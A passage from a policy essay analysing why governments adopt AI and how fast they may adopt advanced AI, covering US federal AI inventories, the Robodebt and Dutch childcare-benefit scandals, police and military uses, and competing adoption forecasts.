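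The staff cuts of 2025 offer a better test. Agencies lost different shares of their workforce within months, for reasons that had little to do with AI. If need drives adoption, the agencies that lost the largest shares of their staff should have added the most AI uses for their size, whereas if capacity matters more, they should have added the fewest. Brookings did not make this comparison, but it could be done with the inventories and federal employment records.

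Ideology is a poor explanation for the total number of AI uses in the inventories, which grew under both parties. It may better explain AI use in the parts of government that the inventories omit. The administration's political aims have affected AI use most visibly in defense, intelligence and DOGE, so the public record probably understates ideology's influence. One purchasing record suggests that this influence has limits. In November, GSA's price list for every federal agency included Claude, weeks after reports that the Defense Department had stopped using it. Ideology also seems to have hindered adoption, because the administration wanted fewer federal employees as well as more AI, and cutting staff probably removed some of the specialists it needed to expand AI use.

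The wish to look modern would explain the number of pilots, and why officials tend to announce how many people have access to AI tools rather than how many use them. It would also explain why the government's purchasing page now offers "SI", or super intelligence, the name a 2026 executive order gave to AI. In Britain, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticized ministers over a supposed £45 billion in annual savings, and warned that such claims teach civil servants that optimism is rewarded more than achievement.

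But the public never sees many of the tools on the lists. Most of the uses in New Zealand are for government employees, and many of the American ones are for back-office work. Software that sorts invoices brings a government little publicity. Signaling probably influences how governments describe AI more than which tools they buy, though a one-dollar chatbot is cheap enough to buy just for the announcement.

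Capacity best explains what happens after the first trial. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that American states have moved quickly on governance and experiments, but more slowly on expanding AI and measuring its results. Government Technology reports from the same study that nearly every state has run a pilot, but few have built AI into their operations. The share of federal AI uses still in pilots, the role of contractors in most working systems and New Zealand's list of obstacles also support this explanation.

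Capacity does less to explain the rapid growth in the number of projects, which continued while AI hiring fell. Wealth and size may also matter less for simple tools from now on, since small agencies can get the same chatbots as large ones.

The timing of the record fits orders from above very well, because agencies report more when told to, but such orders produce useful information less reliably. Since February 2025, Australia has required its departments and agencies to publish statements about their AI. A year later, researchers found many of these statements hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)).

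But orders may help in a smaller way, by making clear that staff are allowed to use AI. Federal technologists told Brookings that White House directives under both Biden and Trump gave them cover to experiment. Nearly a fifth of the non-users in InnovateUS's survey did not know whether they were allowed to use AI at work. A clear rule from their employer could settle that much faster than a hiring program could bring in specialists.

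## How AI enters and leaves decisions on benefits, policing and war

Most uses in the federal inventories, such as summarizing meetings or searching documents, involve no important decisions about anyone. A government takes on much larger risks when it lets software influence who gets a benefit, whom the police stop or what a missile hits. The causes of ordinary adoption may therefore not explain why governments use AI in these decisions.

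### From advice to decision

Officials usually hand a decision to software in steps, each of which looks small. In a benefits office, the steps might be as follows.

| Step | What the tool does | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Summarizes the file or writes the letter | Reads the file and decides |
| Rank | Orders claims by urgency or risk of fraud | Decides which claims to examine, starting from the top |
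| Recommend | Proposes an outcome for each claim | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Act by default | Carries out the outcome unless a person objects | Deals with objections |

The savings grow as a tool takes over more of the work, which gives a budget office a reason to keep expanding its role. If a claim takes staff 30 minutes, including five for the letter, a tool that drafts the letter saves at most a sixth of their time. One that decides every claim, and leaves staff only the one in ten that claimants dispute, saves about 90%.

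An official can also lose influence when the rules stay the same and she still formally decides every claim. If she handles 20 claims in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has more than 20 minutes for each. If her manager gives her a tool that recommends outcomes and raises her quota to 150, she has three minutes for each and will mostly accept what the tool recommends.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) covers when a hiring tool becomes the "principal basis" for an American agency's decision, which is the test for a high-impact use case. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. Under his guidance, a tool that summarizes an applicant's documents usually does not meet the test if an official reads the documents and reaches an independent judgment. If officials in practice approve the output without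 checking the record, the tool is the principal basis. But Kupor also urged agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring, and each agency judges its own tools. An agency that wants faster hiring therefore also decides whether its officials are reading carefully enough.

### What US agencies count as high-impact

In the 2024 inventory, agencies had to flag AI uses that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting rights or safety, and they flagged 351. The Trump administration then narrowed the test to uses whose output is the principal basis for such outcomes. Agencies flagged 445 uses in 2025, according to Brookings, but the flagged share of all listed uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

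In 2024, agencies flagged 207 of the uses that Brookings could match across the two years. Of these, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the downgraded tools sorts threats for FBI field offices. Eight other uses gained the label. If the rest of the inventory changed in the same way, the new test alone would have cut the 351 flagged uses to about 310, so the underlying increase was closer to 135 than to the 94 in the totals. But the matched uses may not be typical.

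Offices also apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ruled that tools were not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labeled similar uses high-impact. Two Justice Department offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Friedler says it is much easier to establish whether a tool is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis.

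The agencies differ far more than the overall share suggests. The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganizes the budget office's data, and the last column comes from Brookings.

| Agency | High-impact uses, 2025 | Share of its listed uses | Share of its listed uses that support its main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 of 367 | 59% | 45% (health care) |
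| Justice | 114 of 314 | 36% | 54% (law enforcement) |
| Social Security Administration | 9 of 33 | 27% | 52% (services and benefits) |
| Homeland Security | 55 of 238 | 23% | 36% (law enforcement) |

The departments of Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security have 86% of all high-impact uses. The work an agency does seems to explain this better than any motive for buying AI. A hospital system that uses software to read scans has a high-impact use almost automatically, whereas a research agency can run hundreds of models without affecting anyone's rights. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reported that Veterans Affairs also had most of the flagged uses in 2024, nearly all in health care. But the Department of Health and Human Services flagged only two of its 447 uses, so part of the difference must come from how agencies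 apply the label.

Agencies must test high-impact tools, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in service lacked some of the required information about these safeguards. Only 16 of all 445 high-impact uses had an established appeal process on record. Agencies had filed their lists of uses by early 2026, before the April 3 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, so some of the information was missing because the work was not yet due.

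Agencies responded to the deadline in different ways, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for the 90 high-impact tools it had in service and withdrew four others. The Department of Energy relabeled its two high-impact tools, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact. Homeland Security missed the deadline and published its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), ICE moved a license plate tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to the pilot stage, where the safeguards mostly do not apply, and deleted the tool's safeguard entries.

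Relabeling can be correct, since a general writing assistant probably isn't the principal basis for any decision. But under the order an agency could comply by doing the required work, stopping the tool or changing its description, and changing the description took the least effort. A forecaster who counts high-impact uses will therefore measure changes in paperwork as well as changes in what software decides.

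### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme moved welfare debt collection almost directly to the last step, where software acts unless a person objects. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The conservative coalition that won the 2013 election had made budget control its second priority. In January 2015 the new minister for social services, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat." The Department of Human Services soon proposed to recover benefits from people who had supposedly declared too little income. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this one.

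Staff had been checking about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the biggest gaps between declared income and tax records, and had probably already recovered most of the money. The new plan covered 866,857 gaps from three years, which would have taken staff 43 years to check at that rate. The department therefore needed automation for this, but only because ministers wanted savings on that scale. The minister's wish to look tough on welfare also played a part, whereas Albania's prime minister wanted to look modern.

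The software took the yearly income an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and correctly claimed benefits in the other 13, when she earned nothing. The software would treat this as A$1,000 in each of the 26. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,850 in all, and could add a 10% penalty. She would owe nothing, because the law based her benefit on what she actually earned each fortnight.

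Before Robodebt, officers would ask a recipient's employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from more than five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department nevertheless expanded from a limited trial of about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By late January 2017 it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

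Many people and institutions could have stopped the scheme earlier. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by Christmas 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, then accepted the department's assurances. When tribunal members set aside individual debts, the department fixed those cases but ignored the reasoning, which was easier because the decisions were unpublished. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version.

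The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) also found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found no corrupt conduct by four other people the inquiry had referred to it.

Two court cases ended the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to zero to avoid a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior lawyer, who concluded in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case and stopped raising debts this way in November 2019, almost three years after the public outcry. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services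 Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Reuters (2025) put the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had expected.

Australia has since changed how departments present legal advice to cabinet and answer the Ombudsman, but it has been slower to regulate automation itself. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published business rules and a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. In July, Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government would develop such a framework. In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create it (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026).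 The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

Automation has continued. A disability insurance bill that Parliament debated in June 2026 would let software make even discretionary decisions, according to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Critics said the bill was missing the same safeguards as Robodebt.

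### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the account later. In 2013, news reports revealed that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits. Members of parliament demanded a crackdown, and the government expected the extra enforcement to pay for itself. As in Australia, the government had both political and financial reasons to act, and a fraud scandal determined when it did.

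From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials did not learn why a score was high. The model only ranked applications and did not decide them. But being investigated was itself a burden, and reviewers who know only that a file is suspicious have a reason to keep looking until they find something.

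Small mistakes could then have severe consequences, because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A family that had received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid its own €200 share of the cost could have to return the whole €10,000. The authority also refused workable repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. Separately from the model, a fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many with a migrant background, and some lost their homes.

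Parents' lawyers, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the practice over several years. The highest administrative court, which had long upheld the all-or-nothing reading, abandoned it in October 2019, and the authority stopped using the model in July 2020. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March.

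The government has since offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, and in 2022 it opened a public register of government algorithms. The data protection authority fined the tax authority and began coordinating the supervision of algorithms. These steps came too late to stop a similar problem at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. For years, DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to check on whether they really lived away from their parents. The government apologized in 2024 because the checks had fallen disproportionately on students with a migrant background.

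### What carries over to today's AI

Both systems were much simpler than the AI on sale in 2026. Robodebt divided one number by the length of an employment period and applied some rules. The Dutch model learned from data but produced only a score. A current AI agent could read payslips, write to employers and find that someone had worked for only half the year, so it would probably avoid the error that made Robodebt notorious.

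More capable AI would not have given Robodebt the legal authority it lacked, or made the Dutch tax authority's reading of the law less harsh. Dutch officials, unlike Robodebt's software, could have reviewed a file and used their judgment, but the rule they applied left little room for it. More capable AI might even make such a rule more damaging, because an agency could enforce it in every case, not only those its staff had time for. A well-written explanation could also make a wrong debt more convincing to the person who receives it.

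Better AI helps most where the agency wants to find out whether it is wrong. Australian officials had that information by early 2017 but defended the scheme, because admitting the error would have meant giving up savings that were already in the budget and that ministers had publicly promised. The motives that led to the software's adoption also kept it running. People with no stake in the savings, mainly in courts and parliaments, had to force its removal, which took about three years in both countries.

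### Police tools

The evidence on why American police departments buy AI is weaker than the evidence from China, where police bought facial recognition after unrest. Wesley Skogan and Susan Hartnett's *The Diffusion of Information Technology in Policing* (2005) came close to testing why departments adopt technology, though it studied an ordinary database. Chicago's police offered nearby agencies free access to their crime records, and agencies joined sooner if they had more outside contacts, more experience with databases and more skilled staff. Price could not explain these differences, so the finding supports the capacity explanation. A national survey that Kevin Strom led for the Justice Department's research institute found no strong link between a department's policing strategy and the technology it used, which suggests that a police chief's philosophy does little to predict what the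 department buys.

Federal money also mattered for predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. In 2009 the institute gave several police agencies grants to plan it. A grant falls somewhere between a mandate and an opportunity, and when a department starts because one is available, the timing may have little to do with its crime rate.

Sometimes employees began using AI with hardly any decision by their agency. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that employees of more than 1,800 public agencies had tried the facial recognition app Clearview AI, often through free trials, and that some of their superiors had not known. Researchers counting contracts would have missed agencies that had only free trials, and counting searches would have led them to treat officers' curiosity as a department's choice.

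The records of departments that dropped AI tools reveal more about motive, because someone usually had to justify the change. Several of these departments had found little benefit from the tools.

- In Shreveport, Louisiana, the research organization RAND found in 2014 that a trial of predictive policing had not significantly reduced property crime, though districts had applied it unevenly.
- Chicago scored people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. RAND found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city ended the program in 2019.
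- Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, which forecast the location of crimes, in April 2020. Its chief cited the budget, a year after the department's inspector general had been unable to establish whether the software worked.
- Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

Reporters at The Markup later checked 23,631 PredPol forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 0.5% matched a reported crime. A police captain told them that the department had dropped the software because it hardly used it. A department that needed the forecasts would have discovered how inaccurate they were much sooner.

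Political pressure has led governments both to restrict police use of facial recognition and to relax those restrictions. New Orleans banned most police use in 2020 and allowed it again for serious crimes in 2022, when violent crime had risen. Virginia restricted its use by local police in 2021 and loosened the restriction a year later. Ideology may explain the restrictions and need their loosening, since the protests of 2020 made surveillance politically risky and the rise in killings made it risky to go without.

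Federal agencies give fewer reasons for retiring AI tools. In 2026 ICE retired its "Hurricane Score," which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on the risk that they would disappear while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped as intended. She may be right, but an explanation from ICE would be more useful. A rule requiring agencies to explain every tool they retire would give researchers data they now lack on why tools are dropped.

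### AI in the armed forces

The inventories leave out the Defense Department, so public information about its AI comes from officials, directives and the press. The department uses AI for tasks ranging from office work to choosing targets.

The military uses AI most widely for ordinary office work such as drafting, research and document analysis. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, to about three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. The cheap chatbot deals offered to other federal agencies have a similar purpose, and nothing suggests that the military's reasons for adopting chatbots are very different.

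Decision support matters more. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the department used Claude, through its contract with Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. During the campaign against Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said AI had cut some work from days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

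How much such a decision means depends on the time and information behind it. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and knew that about one mark in ten was wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts cross-check against other intelligence. If the officers are right, the software was the principal basis for the strikes in Kupor's sense, even though a person approved each one.

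American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use. Some kinds are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, so the directive leaves room for a commander to approve an area and a period of time and let the weapon select targets within them.

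### Is rivalry a need, an ideology or a signal?

Governments often justify military AI by pointing to a rival. This resembles a need, because an army that decides more slowly than its enemy has a performance gap. The gap is easy to see in Ukraine, where Russian jamming cuts the radio link between drones and their pilots. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that drones able to steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled drones. Any government in that position would want the software, whatever its politics.

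No one can observe the gap directly in peacetime. The rival sets the target, keeps its progress secret and may exaggerate it, so a government has to act on an estimate. Suppose two rivals each choose between requiring human approval of strikes and delegating strikes to software. Each values the results as follows, with higher numbers better.

| | Rival requires approval | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
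| We require approval | 4 | 0 |
| We delegate | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both require approval. If p is the probability that the rival delegates, requiring approval is worth 4(1 − p) on average and delegating is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Delegating is worth more when p is above one third, so a government that believes its rival is that likely to delegate will do so too, even if it would prefer restraint on both sides.

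Ideology affects that estimate. Two administrations with the same intelligence may judge the rival differently or disagree about how bad an accident would be, which changes the numbers in the table. The directive's standard of human judgment stayed in place from the Obama administration through Trump's first term and Biden's, so the parties differed little on it. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in his AI strategy to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. China had not suddenly changed that month, so the change of pace is better evidence for ideology than for need, though a defender of the strategy could reply that the models had improved so much that waiting had become riskier.

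Rivalry also gives governments a reason to publicize their weapons, because a weapon deters only enemies who know about it. A minister who wants to look modern needs only an announcement, but deterrence depends on the rival believing that the system works, which military exercises and wars eventually test. Capacity also limits adoption. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that the money an innovation costs and the amount of reorganization it demands largely determine which states adopt it. Cheap drones lower the financial barrier, but an army still has to change its training and command to use them well.

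Rivals can sometimes change each other's estimates. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement includes no way to check compliance, so it lowers each government's estimate of p only as far as that government trusts the other.

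## What this implies for forecasts of how fast governments will adopt advanced AI

Forecasters disagree by decades about how soon advanced AI will transform institutions, including governments. The disagreement is mostly about whether better AI can remove the obstacles that have slowed governments, such as poor records, cautious managers and complicated purchasing rules.

### Decades or a few years

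Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society "on the timescale of decades". They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet were, so the term allows for large effects. They argue that new methods, the products companies build from them and the adoption of those products each advance at their own pace. A laboratory can develop a method in months, but an agency must then find a suitable product, change its procedures and perhaps wait for a new law.

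AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to consequential decisions. They had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple formulas that were decades old. They argue that the main reason is safety, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

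This is good evidence that institutions are slow to use complicated models in serious decisions, but not that they are slow to hand those decisions to software. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic, and the government expanded it from a small trial to mass use almost at once. If ministers want the savings badly enough, safety concerns may not limit how fast they adopt AI.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks this evidence belongs to an earlier era. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s had to approve it, pay for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military, so slow adoption elsewhere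 in government, such as in archives that still use paper, makes little difference to it. In 2025 the group also expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

As evidence that governments are already adopting AI, the group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Gallup's figure for American public employees in late 2025 was 21%. The group also cites $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies in 2025, but a contract's value is weak evidence of what staff do with the product.

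Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The General Services Administration's chatbot followed the same pattern in its first weeks.

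The two sides differ most on whether capable AI can overcome obstacles outside the technology itself. For governments, the answer probably depends on the obstacle. An AI system that reads old paper files well could turn a town's boxes of permits into usable records. It could also draft security documents and training materials for a small agency that has nobody to write them. But it cannot give an agency legal authority, reach an agreement with a union or answer to parliament when a decision goes wrong. Better AI should therefore speed up adoption most where agencies mainly lack capacity, and least where they need somebody's consent.

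In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can do virtually everything humans can, at least as well as top humans, and do it faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to spread gradually until strong AGI exists, as organizations become convinced that it is reliable and rebuild their work around it. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of strong AGI.

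Part of that statement was soon out of date, because it assumed that AI before strong AGI would be a tool that could not work on its own for long periods. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, described mounting evidence that agents can do so on certain kinds of tasks. They still forecast slow diffusion because their forecast rests on how organizations change, and they said in 2025 that a breakthrough in capabilities should not make anyone doubt it. But they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Forecasters should treat self-improvement as a real possibility, since OpenAI and Anthropic are openly trying to automate their own research.

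Estimates of how much government work AI could do are a poor guide to how fast governments will adopt it. The Tony Blair Institute, for example, used GPT-4 to judge which public-sector tasks AI could automate. Tech Policy Press objects that such studies do not test the technology in real services, where procedures, incentives and rules affect the result. Even if AI could do 40% of a ministry's tasks, the ministry could take three years or thirty to adopt it.

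### Slow, then rushed

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of the research organization Forethought agrees that the US government adopts AI slowly, but warns that it may later adopt it in a hurry. She lists familiar obstacles: too few specialists, awkward purchasing, old computer systems, and staff who gain little if a new tool works and take the blame if it fails. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private job advertisements but stayed at around 0.25% of public ones. Even if government always stays two years behind business, the gap in the quality of their tools will keep growing if AI improves more each year than the year before.

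Vaintrob describes two dangerous outcomes. In one, which the essay calls state capacity collapse, the federal government never catches up. It becomes too ineffective to deal with the problems AI creates, and AI companies in practice regulate themselves. In the other, the government delays for years and then adopts advanced AI quickly after a crisis or a sudden change in priorities. By then it would have less time for testing, the models would be more powerful, and there might be fewer companies to buy from. Vaintrob expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards in a crisis, when those safeguards are most needed.

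One reader asked why a conspicuous failure would make agencies want more AI. Vaintrob clarified that the failure need not involve AI. It could be a foreign attack on government computers that embarrasses the administration, or a terrorist attack that an agency was too slow to prevent. The same reader pointed out that the essay gives no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. Vaintrob offered none in reply, though this was one of the points Vaintrob was more confident about. Another reader doubted that experts outside government could prepare tools for a sudden rush, since agencies would still have to approve and buy the tools and train people to use them.

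If approval and training take as long in a crisis as in ordinary times, a crisis will not cause a rush to adopt AI. Japan's ministry scheduled the final report of its study of agents for more than half a year after announcing the study, while Shenzhen offered DeepSeek to all its agencies within weeks. Adoption in a crisis could follow either pace, depending on whether leaders can waive the usual steps. In most democracies they can waive some of them.

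The first months of Trump's second term in 2025 were a partial test, because the administration's priorities changed suddenly without an outside crisis. Agencies gained access to chatbots and listed many more uses of AI, while advertising fewer jobs for AI specialists. This is close to the combination Vaintrob feared, but mostly involves tools that are not used to make important decisions.

The possibility of a crisis also changes what a forecast should look like. Suppose that crises come at random, one year in ten on average. Suppose also that 5% of the agencies that have not yet given AI a consequential role do so in an ordinary year, and 50% in a crisis year.

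| Crises in ten years | Probability | Agencies with AI in a consequential role after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| One | 39% | 68% |
| Two | 19% | 83% |
| Three or more | 7% | Over 90% |

The average is about 63%, but only the second of the four cases is close to it, so a forecaster who reports only the average hides a wide spread. Using the method of most adoption studies would hide it too, because they treat each agency's chance of adopting in a given year as independent of the others', whereas a crisis hits many agencies in the same year.

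### Rivalry and the cost of reorganizing

Some forecasters expect armed forces to adopt AI fastest because no government wants to fall behind a rival. Vaintrob notes that by August 2023 the Defense Department accounted for 82% of the $675 million that federal agencies had committed to AI contracts, although its share of federal spending on information technology had historically been less than half. These figures fit the rivalry explanation, but they date from before most of today's products existed, and a department that buys more weapons will also sign more contracts for the software inside them.

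Rivalry alone isn't enough for a state to adopt an innovation if Horowitz is right that money and the need to reorganize limit which states can do so. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so only a few navies have operated them well. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but a government can add them without reorganizing its entire army. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it clashed with how they recruited and fought. Newer groups found it easier to adopt. Governments that can't adopt an innovation may try to counter it or ally with a state that has it.

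Companies pay billions to develop a commercial AI model, but an army can use it for a small fraction of that. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that nearly every army will soon use AI for drafting and analysis, which require little reorganization, and that far fewer will rebuild their command around software that recommends or chooses targets. New units may do so before existing ones. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, when war gave it a strong reason to change.

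Cost becomes a barrier again if a government can't rely on a foreign or commercial supplier and has to develop its own model. Even the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic that a supplier may refuse some uses. Rivalry is therefore a good reason to forecast early military adoption in countries that have both strong AI companies and armed forces willing to reorganize, but a weak reason to forecast it everywhere. Rivalry is almost no help in predicting when a welfare office will let AI decide claims.

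### What each cause implies about timing

The explanations for past adoption lead to different forecasts for the next few years, which is useful even if several are partly right.

| Main cause | When adoption should happen | Where a consequential role should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Need | In jumps, within months of a shock | Agencies under sudden strain that still have technical staff |
| Ideology | In splits between governments, with reversals after elections | Work the parties fight over, such as immigration enforcement or benefit fraud |
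| Wish to look modern | Early announcements, then little use for years | Almost nowhere, unless someone inside wants to make the system work |
| Capacity | Slowly, spreading from large agencies to small ones | Large agencies with good records and specialists |
| Mandates | Quickly, with most adoption near a deadline | Whatever the order names, and often nothing beyond it |

Election dates are known in advance, but DellaVigna and Kim's estimates suggest that a change of party control has only a small effect on adoption each year. Forecasters should therefore expect an election to change particular uses gradually and have little effect on most purchases. An order from senior officials can change adoption much faster, as when the Pentagon reportedly stopped using Claude about seven months after deciding to remove it.

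But the Pentagon already knew how to run large language models when it replaced Claude. Mandates also spread civil service rules quickly, but passing the rules did not always change how governments hired. A forecaster who expects a mandate should therefore predict two dates, one for compliance and a later one for real use. The delay between them depends on the government's capacity.

Need can also cause a temporary jump in adoption that looks like a lasting trend. Suppose a recession doubles unemployment claims and ten states bring in AI to sort them. A forecaster who sees ten adoptions in a year, after none in the previous three, might predict another twenty for the following year. If need caused the jump, new adoptions should fall once claims do, and a better forecast would depend on when the next recession comes.

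### What one year of growth can support

The US inventories are the best source for an estimate of growth, and a simple formula turns a yearly growth rate g into a doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The number of listed uses grew by 69% between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate would double in about 1.3 years. High-impact uses grew by about 27%, from 351 to 445, and would double in about 2.9 years.

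Forecasters should not rely much on either number. The first is unstable, since listed uses roughly tripled the year before, implying a doubling time of about 0.6 years. If listed uses kept growing at 69% a year, agencies would list nearly 50,000 in 2030. That is possible, but growth in anything with a ceiling eventually slows, and early data can't show where the ceiling is. Gray's formula for the spread of state laws has the same problem, because it predicts almost the same pattern in the early years whether half the states or all of them eventually adopt a law.

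The government narrowed its definition of high-impact AI between the two counts, so the raw totals are not directly comparable. Judging by the uses that appear in both years, the 2024 total would have been about 310 under the 2025 definition. On that basis, high-impact uses grew by about 44%, from 310 to 445, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 years.

Other errors would mean that the true growth was slower. Agencies reported their tools more fully in 2025, so some of the additional 135 high-impact uses were probably already in operation. If half were, the real increase was from about 378 to 445, or 18%, and the doubling time would be 4.2 years. The estimate also depends on how individual agencies interpret the rules. The Department of Health and Human Services labeled only two of its 447 uses as high-impact. If it had labeled the same share as the government as a whole, the 2025 total would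 have been about 498 with no new tools, and the growth rate would have been 42% instead of 27%.

A reasonable range for the doubling time is therefore two to four years. Five years of growth at these rates would bring the count to between about 1,000 and 2,700 high-impact uses in 2030. This range is not a confidence interval, because two counts give only one growth rate, which is not enough to measure how much growth varies from year to year. A change in the law or in the definition could push the true figure outside it.

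Even an accurate count would not measure how much AI decides. A tool that helps one clinic read scans and a tool that screens a million benefit claims each count as one use. Governments could delegate much more to AI while the number of high-impact uses hardly changes, for example if agencies replaced several small tools with a single AI agent that handles most of their cases. The range also covers only the civilian side of government.

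### What could break the historical pattern

AI may spread differently from websites and civil service rules because its cost per task is falling, staff can use it without permission, agents may need less integration, and governments now restrict access to the strongest models.

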